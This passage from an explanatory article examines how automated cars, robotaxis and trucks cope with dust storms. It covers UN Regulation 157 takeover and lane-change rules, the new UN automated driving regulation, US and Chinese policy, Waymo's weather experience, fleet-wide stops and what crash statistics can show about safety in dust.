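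The regulation lists "inclement weather" as unplanned. This fits a dust channel that forms without warning, but not a haboob that forecasters have tracked for half an hour. The regulation therefore doesn't clearly require a car that receives a dust warning by radio to act on it before its own sensors detect the dust.

The takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and include vibration, unless the car is standing still. The car must stop any film or game on its built-in screens as soon as the request begins. It must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, but text explaining the reason is optional, so the driver may not learn that there is dust ahead.

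If the driver does nothing, the car must wait the full 10 seconds before beginning the automatic stop, unless it has a severe failure. The regulation describes this as a rare fault of the kind expected in essential components. A failed sensor counts only if something else also threatens safe operation. Dust can blind a lidar that has no fault, so this exception may not apply. The carmaker has to declare which failures it treats as severe.

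If a car traveling at 108 km/h brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during the 10-second wait, it covers 200 m in the dust instead of 300 m and has slowed to 36 km/h when the automatic stop begins.

The car must stop in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, the area beside the road or its own lane. If it has to cross another lane to get there and its sensors detect nothing behind, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching at the edge of their range, travelling at up to 30 km/h above the speed limit. It should then change lanes only if that vehicle could avoid hitting the car by braking at no more than 3.7 m/s².

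On a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h, a car travelling at 108 km/h would have to see at least 33 m behind it to move into a slower lane. At 72 km/h it would have to see at least 73 m, because the vehicle that the regulation assumes is approaching from behind would be catching up faster. Both distances are based on the regulation's shortest reaction time, which is zero. Slowing down in dust is usually right, but it can leave a car in the fast lane unable to move over because it can't see far enough behind.

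Moving from the slow lane to the hard shoulder is much easier, because the regulation assumes that a vehicle on the shoulder travels at no more than 80 km/h. A car at 72 km/h then needs a rear sensing range of only about 11 m, so a Level 3 car would do better to stay in the slow lane in places where dust is likely.

### Who decides which weather is too bad?

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both sold Level 3 systems in Germany. Alavi and colleagues note in their lidar research that carmakers switch such systems off in bad weather. The regulation lets each carmaker choose its own limit, so two Level 3 cars may hand control back to the driver in different conditions.

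ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, gives carmakers a common vocabulary for describing a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. It lists sand and dust as airborne particles, alongside fog, smoke and volcanic ash. Carmakers can use it to state whether a system is meant to work in dust, but the standard doesn't set the visibility at which a car must stop driving itself.

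What the car must detect depends on how the carmaker words the limit. A limit of "no dust storms" requires the car to recognise a dust storm, which it might mistake for fog or haze. Testers can check a limit of "visibility of at least 200 m", but the car then has to measure visibility accurately, both around it and ahead. Different kinds of particles can also affect a lidar differently at the same visibility.

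A single legal threshold for all cars would be easy to compare and enforce, but it would treat a car with good radar like one with only cameras, even though the radar may detect a truck that the cameras cannot. A better rule might require every car to be able to stop within the distance at which it detects a dark, stationary vehicle in the current conditions. Regulation 157 already comes close to this, but it lacks a specified dark target and a public test in dust.

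### The new UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without constant supervision. The rules cover cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. They also cover Level 3, and a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would let carmakers choose to have a motorway system approved under them instead of Regulation 157.

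The rules are not yet in force under the main UN agreement on vehicle approval. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the rules on 30 July, and those countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the rules will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation 185.

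The draft rules require an automated vehicle to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The carmaker has to show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. It must also describe the conditions in which the system is meant to work, including weather and lighting. But the rules set no numerical performance limits and require no particular technology, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

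Comparing the car with a careful human is harder in dust than in ordinary traffic. A careful driver follows official advice and leaves the highway before the dust arrives, so a car that keeps going might fall short of that standard even if it drives better than the people around it. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argued in comments to NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases, because otherwise the carmaker alone decides whether its evidence is good enough.

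Regulators are already discussing changes that would matter in dust. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed that a car should bring itself to a safe stop, instead of starting a handover, when too little time is left for the driver. Summaries on GlobalAutoRegs describe this and several related proposals:

- An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handover. This would make it easier to warn a driver about a distant haze.
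- The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and could increase it again if the driver was not controlling the car safely.
- A driver would count as ready only after responding appropriately to the request, in addition to looking at the road and being in a position to drive.

The first of these would let a car use the several minutes of warning that drivers often have before a haboob arrives. The proposal for a safe stop would help when a dust channel appears with almost no warning, but none of these proposals would help a car that doesn't recognise the dust.

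### The United States and China

The United States, along with Canada and China, voted for a parallel version of the rules under a separate agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The vote does not make them US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must decide whether to adopt all or part of the text, and must give a reason if it cannot. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

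In March 2026, the US had no comparable federal regulation for automated driving, according to Sidley. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate suspected defects afterwards, as it is doing with Tesla. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would give NHTSA more authority and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with public comments open until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include remote assistance, driverless operation and the skills an automated vehicle should have, but none is specifically about weather. For now, an operator in Arizona has much more freedom to set its own dust limits than a carmaker seeking approval in Europe.

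China's binding standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, published in July 2026, applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a Level 3 driver fails to take over, the car must stop automatically and be able to change lanes to do so.

### What replaces the driver in a robotaxi

The operator of a driverless service can learn that a storm is coming before its cars' sensors detect it. It can then stop accepting trips, send empty cars to a depot and let cars with passengers finish their journeys. Weather radar can give about 40 minutes' warning of a haboob, which is enough time to finish most city trips, but a dust channel may leave no time.

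The operator can also keep its cars off dangerous roads. Dust crashes cluster on short stretches of highway, such as the one near Picacho Peak, so avoiding them on windy days could remove much of the local risk. This works only where crash records or maps already show the danger. For example, a list made a year earlier might not have included the drained reservoirs near Pueblo.

Remote staff can help a car that is already in difficulty. A British paper from October 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, sorts remote support into four kinds:

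- **Remote termination** disables the automated system until staff allow it to operate again.
- **Fleet management** means watching over vehicles without driving them.
- **Remote assistance** gives the car information while it continues to drive itself.
- **Remote driving** means that a person steers and brakes from a distance.

In dust, remote assistance looks more useful than remote driving. Staff may not see the road any better than the car does, but they can check weather radar, official warnings and the positions of other cars in the fleet. They could tell a car that the dust is only 500 m wide or that another car has stopped ahead.

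The final safeguard is an automatic stop, which must work even if the car loses contact with the staff. The British paper suggests possible new requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

### Waymo's weather limits in practice

In a 2019 blog post, Waymo wrote that it was designing its system to use radar and lidar to help detect other road users in a haboob. Its cars were meant to recognise sudden extreme weather and stop safely until conditions improved. The post did not specify the visibility below which they would stop.

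Two years later, Waymo's *A fog blog* described how its cars detected local fog and adjusted their driving. The company collected fog data with weather instruments mounted on cars, simulated bad weather, and cleaned its sensors with puffs of air and wipers. Waymo called fog with a visibility of 500 m "very foggy". In such fog, 55% of the light from a car 100 m away gets through. In dust with a visibility of 50 m, only 0.25% does, so good results in San Francisco fog would be little evidence of how the cars would perform in a severe dust storm.

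On 25 August 2025, a large haboob crossed Phoenix while Waymo cars were on the streets. Phoenix New Times' *Waymo records apocalyptic drive through epic Phoenix haboob* (2025) describes a time-lapse video in which one of them keeps driving as the sky turns dark orange, then stops at a fallen tree and steers around it. This is evidence that a robotaxi can handle at least one unexpected obstacle during a haboob.

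The time-lapse video is weak evidence about thick dust, though. The article gives no measured visibility, and the camera could evidently still record the street. City traffic is slower than highway traffic, and a time-lapse doesn't show how fast the car was going. It is also unclear whether remote staff helped. People are more likely to share a video of a dramatic success than one of a car waiting at the kerb.

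Arizona officially advises drivers to pull over in such a storm. Waymo's software may have correctly determined that the car's sensors were detecting enough to continue, or it may have failed to detect that the car should stop. The video doesn't show which happened, and finding out would require both the car's sensor data and Waymo's stopping threshold.

In 2026, Waymo issued a recall over flooding and paused service because of weather. The recall shows that even an experienced operator can find a serious weather problem after its cars are in service. An operator can also withdraw its whole fleet from bad weather, which no carmaker can do with privately owned cars.

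How Waymo's cars handle flooding doesn't show how well their sensors work in dust. A car may detect a flooded road clearly but misjudge the water's depth, whereas dust hides the road. Floods also tend to return to the same low places, which an operator can mark on a map, but a dust cloud can move onto a road that was safe a minute earlier.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

In dust, some human drivers leave the road early, some slow down and some carry on. Robotaxis from one company run the same software, so if dust pushes visibility below their limit, they may all stop within the same minute. Stopping can be reasonable for one car, but many cars stopping at once can block a road to other traffic, including ambulances and fire engines.

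Remote staff may also face far more requests than they can handle. The US and China together had about 8,000 robotaxis in more than two dozen cities in 2025, or roughly 300 per city, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. If all 300 in a city stopped in a dust storm and each needed three minutes of help, ten staff would need an hour and a half to deal with them all.

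The agency expects at least 700,000 robotaxis by 2035. If 40 cities shared them equally, each city would have 17,500 and would need more than 580 staff to clear them in the same time.

Something similar happened on a small scale in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at about the same time, and the backlog left some stopped in traffic. In dust, other drivers would also have trouble seeing the stopped cars.

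An operator could reduce this risk by withdrawing its cars in stages before the storm arrives and assigning them to different stopping places. The cars would need to leave the lane without help. A safety case that covers only one car at a time would leave out this problem, so regulators should ask what happens when the entire fleet reaches its weather limit at once.

### Driverless trucks on highways and in mines

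A driverless truck needs more room to stop than a car. With 50 m of visibility, the stopping formula used earlier gives a maximum speed of 57 km/h for a loaded truck that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s², compared with 72 km/h for a car. A truck is also harder to park, because soft sand that supports a car may not support a 30-tonne truck.

Trucks have one advantage over robotaxis because they usually run between fixed depots. An operator can check the forecast for the entire route, delay departure, and map rest areas and exits with enough space for a truck. But a desert trip can take many hours, and the forecast at departure may not include a dust channel that forms that afternoon.

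Mines are much easier to automate because their operators control the whole site. Operators can spray the roads with water to keep dust down, keep people out of the area and track every vehicle by radio. If dust becomes too thick, they can stop all the trucks from the control room. A haul truck travelling at 40 km/h, reacting in half a second and braking at 2 m/s², needs about 36 m to stop, compared with about 156 m for the highway truck at 105 km/h.

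Stopping in the lane is often a sound response in a mine because the system can also stop the truck behind. On a public highway, the truck behind may have a human driver who can't see the stopped vehicle in time to stop. Results from mines can therefore show whether sensors and dust filters work in real dust, but not whether stopping is safe in mixed traffic.

### What a good safety record can show about dust

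Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million km) up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but dust is so rare that it hardly affects the result.

Suppose Waymo's cars drove 1 km in every 100,000 in thick dust, or about 4,350 km in total. Suppose also that people have 2.5 injury crashes per million km in ordinary conditions and ten times as many in dust. If Waymo's cars were no better than people in dust, they would average about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. They would most likely have none, and the overall figure would still be 82%.

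Even without a single crash, Waymo would need to drive about 120,000 km in dust to show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less often in dust than human drivers do. If 1 km in every 100,000 is driven in dust, that would take 12 billion km of ordinary service. If the company pauses service whenever dust is likely, it may never reach 120,000 km in dust. The pause may be the right decision, but a record without dust crashes would then not show that the cars can drive in dust, because they would have avoided it.

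Near misses are more common than crashes and could provide evidence sooner. A European Commission presentation summarised on GlobalAutoRegs reports tests of two near-miss measures on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. But in dust, a car can't record a near miss with a vehicle it never detected, so researchers would also need data from radar or roadside instruments.

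The data cars already have to store would not be enough. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to record the time of each takeover request and the type of cause, but the category "unplanned event" covers roadworks as well as bad weather. The car doesn't have to record visibility. Its clock may also be off by a second either way, which matters when a car can go from clear air into thick dust in three seconds.

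Consumer Reports wants companies to report whether a vehicle was outside its design domain, whether it requested a takeover or began an automatic stop, whether remote staff were involved, and how far the fleet drove. To show how safe their cars are in dust, operators would also have to publish:

- the distance driven at different levels of visibility, with dust listed separately from fog and rain
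- the visibility at which cars slow down, stop or refuse to start a trip
- the time between the first loss of visibility and the car's response, including cases in which it did not respond
- where each car stopped, how long it stayed there and whether another vehicle hit it or nearly did
- when and where the operator paused service, and how many cars were still on the road when the dust arrived

Operators could release most of this without revealing how their software works. Each operator will encounter few storms, so regulators would learn more by requiring all operators to use the same visibility levels and then combining the data.
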